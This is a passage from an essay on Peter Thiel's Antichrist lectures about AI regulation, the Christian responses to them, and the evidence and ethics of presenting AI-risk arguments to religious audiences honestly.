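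He has since given the lectures in Paris, Rome and Nashville. He and Sam Wolfe also wrote two essays for First Things (2026), a conservative religious journal. The theologian Douglas Farrow reports that the first was the journal's second most popular article of 2025. The second, published in July 2026, describes the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who talks about ethics and global coordination. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that they draw on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist wins people over with peace and good works.

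In Nashville, Thiel accused Pope Leo of using AI to distract people from the church's sexual abuse scandals, according to recordings obtained by Politico. Tuddenham also quotes Thiel saying that effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work, had "brainwashed" many people in the field.

Thiel's reasoning has the same form as a precursor reading. In his view, an AI treaty prepares the institutions the Antichrist will use, even though it is not itself the Antichrist's government. Telling Thiel's followers that nobody has proposed a world government will therefore not satisfy them, just as telling Tom Gilbreath that a digital ID is not the Mark will not satisfy him.

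A better reply would address the second and third steps. Many safety measures don't need a global authority. A national law can require a company to test its models or admit outside inspectors, and a treaty can leave each country its own courts, army and right to withdraw. But Thiel's worry has some substance, because governments could enforce a worldwide halt only by inspecting computing facilities in many countries, and whoever controlled the inspections would have considerable power. Advocates of a halt need to explain who would oversee the inspectors.

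Thiel also says much less about how uncontrolled AI might produce a tyrant. A company or government with far more capable AI than anyone else could dominate trade without any treaty. The columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist could use Palantir's surveillance technology. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence feared that AI would take away people's freedom, so they and Thiel both claim to be defending it.

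Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. This is a reason to examine Thiel's argument carefully, but a self-interested argument can still be correct. Lichtenberg's more damaging criticism is that if regulators serve the Antichrist, no one can discuss in good faith whether a particular regulation is well designed.

### Replies from Christians

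Benanti called Thiel's plan for the Rome lectures a "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*. Yuin Labs' *Termites* quotes the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro's objection that, on Thiel's account, any attempt to regulate AI or slow its development prepares the way for the Antichrist. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, a reply to the second essay, Farrow rejects the claim that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist. Farrow is right, since Elder Parthenios on Mount Athos and Hal Lindsey's ministry were both warning about the Antichrist in 2025.

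Protestants have also criticized Thiel. In *The Antichrist?* (2026), published in Evangelicals Now, the evangelical writer Leonardo de Chirico accuses him of mixing eschatology with "post-democratic and plutocratic" politics. *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age* (2026), published in the conservative Christian outlet The Washington Stand, is more sympathetic. It says Thiel is wrong about some things but declines to side with the people protesting against him in Rome.

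Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* objects to Thiel's attack on theologians who work for peace through dialogue between religions. Someone who accepts Thiel's argument could see an AI safety campaign's statement signed by rabbis, bishops and pastors as the beginnings of a single world religion, even though organisers may expect it to reassure believers.

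Leading AI developers also disagree with Thiel. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Their support may not impress Thiel's audience, because critics can say that powerful companies and governments want the same thing.

### Common advice and the evidence for it

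| Advice | Closest evidence | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use trusted messengers | Experiments on vaccines and masks | Plausible, but untested |
| Avoid apocalyptic language | Surveys of end-times belief | Judgement |
| State limits on power and a right to refuse | Disputes over identity systems | Judgement |
| Do not mock believers | Interviews about vaccination | Judgement |
| Do not feign belief | No direct test | Mainly an ethical rule |

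The vaccine experiments suggest choosing a speaker who understands AI and shares the audience's faith, as Collins understood vaccines and shared his audience's faith. A pastor who knows little about AI may be trusted on the moral question but could repeat technical mistakes, while an engineer without religious ties may get the technical details right but not be trusted on the moral question. The two could speak together, though nobody has tested whether that works better.

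Avoiding apocalyptic language is sensible because, although it might well attract attention, the speaker can't control how listeners act on it. Somebody who hears that AI is the beast might support a ban, refuse to use a hospital's software, or decide that God has already settled the outcome. In the survey by Billet's team, people who more strongly expected a supernatural end to the world gave less support to extreme action against global risks.

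A speaker who thinks AI could kill everyone should still say so. It is safer to explain how it might happen, how likely the speaker thinks it is, and what evidence would change that estimate. Listeners can then check the warning as a forecast, unlike the claim that a technology is a precursor to the mark of the beast, which fits every outcome. The speaker can answer questions about Revelation without building the talk around it.

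Limits on power matter most to people who share Thiel's fear. A proposal for inspecting AI companies could state what inspectors may examine, when their powers expire and which court hears complaints. It could also say that the rules apply to developers of the most powerful systems and do not require ordinary people to register. Officials in Fiji gave church leaders a similar reassurance by promising that the national ID would be voluntary.

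The right to refuse should belong to individuals and not to AI companies, because a safety rule that companies could ignore would be useless. Individuals might use the right to see a human doctor or apply for a benefit without using AI. A believer could then avoid a system they considered sinful, while its developer remained subject to the law.

Some evidence suggests that tone matters. *Faith and vaccination*, a review of research on religion and vaccine hesitancy, describes interviews in which members of religious communities felt that their regional government was disparaging their choices. One participant thought a politician was "making fun and singling us out". Ridicule has no obvious benefit for officials, though the interviews do not show that politer messages would have led more people to get vaccinated.

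### The ethics of tailoring

A speaker can tailor a message by choosing, from several true reasons, the one that matters most to the listener. For example, the speaker might discuss human dignity with Catholics and the dangers of concentrated power with Baptists. This is ordinary courtesy as long as the speaker believes both reasons and would let each audience hear what the other was told.

The evangelical letter to Trump is clearly tailored to its recipient. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI*, the signatories wrote of working together "to make America great and to make our shared world safe", and signed off "Respectfully and with Admiration, always". The leaders may have meant every word, but a campaigner who privately despised Trump could not honestly sign it.

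Feigning belief is worse, because it wins people's trust by deceiving them about the reason for that trust. Chu and colleagues tested a real Christian describing his own faith, so their results don't support atheists borrowing religious phrases. Olah's presence at the launch of the encyclical shows that an unbeliever can take part openly. A campaigner who pretended to be devout could be exposed in the same way as the Antichrist in Solovyov's story, when an elderly monk asks him what he personally believes about Christ.

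Honesty also requires disclosing who funds outreach to religious publics. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) announced training materials for pastors, imams and religious educators, and named the Future of Life Institute as the project's supporter. Congregations should be told this when their own pastor uses the materials, since most will never read the press release. Otherwise they could mistake a funded campaign for their pastor's independent judgement.

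Clergy take a risk when they pass on a warning about AI. A pastor who presents a contested forecast as a religious duty uses the authority of the office to support a claim that scripture does not settle. If the forecast fails, the pastor may lose trust that took decades to earn. Campaigners should therefore give clergy the strongest objections along with the warning, and accept that some will decline to endorse the warning after studying both.
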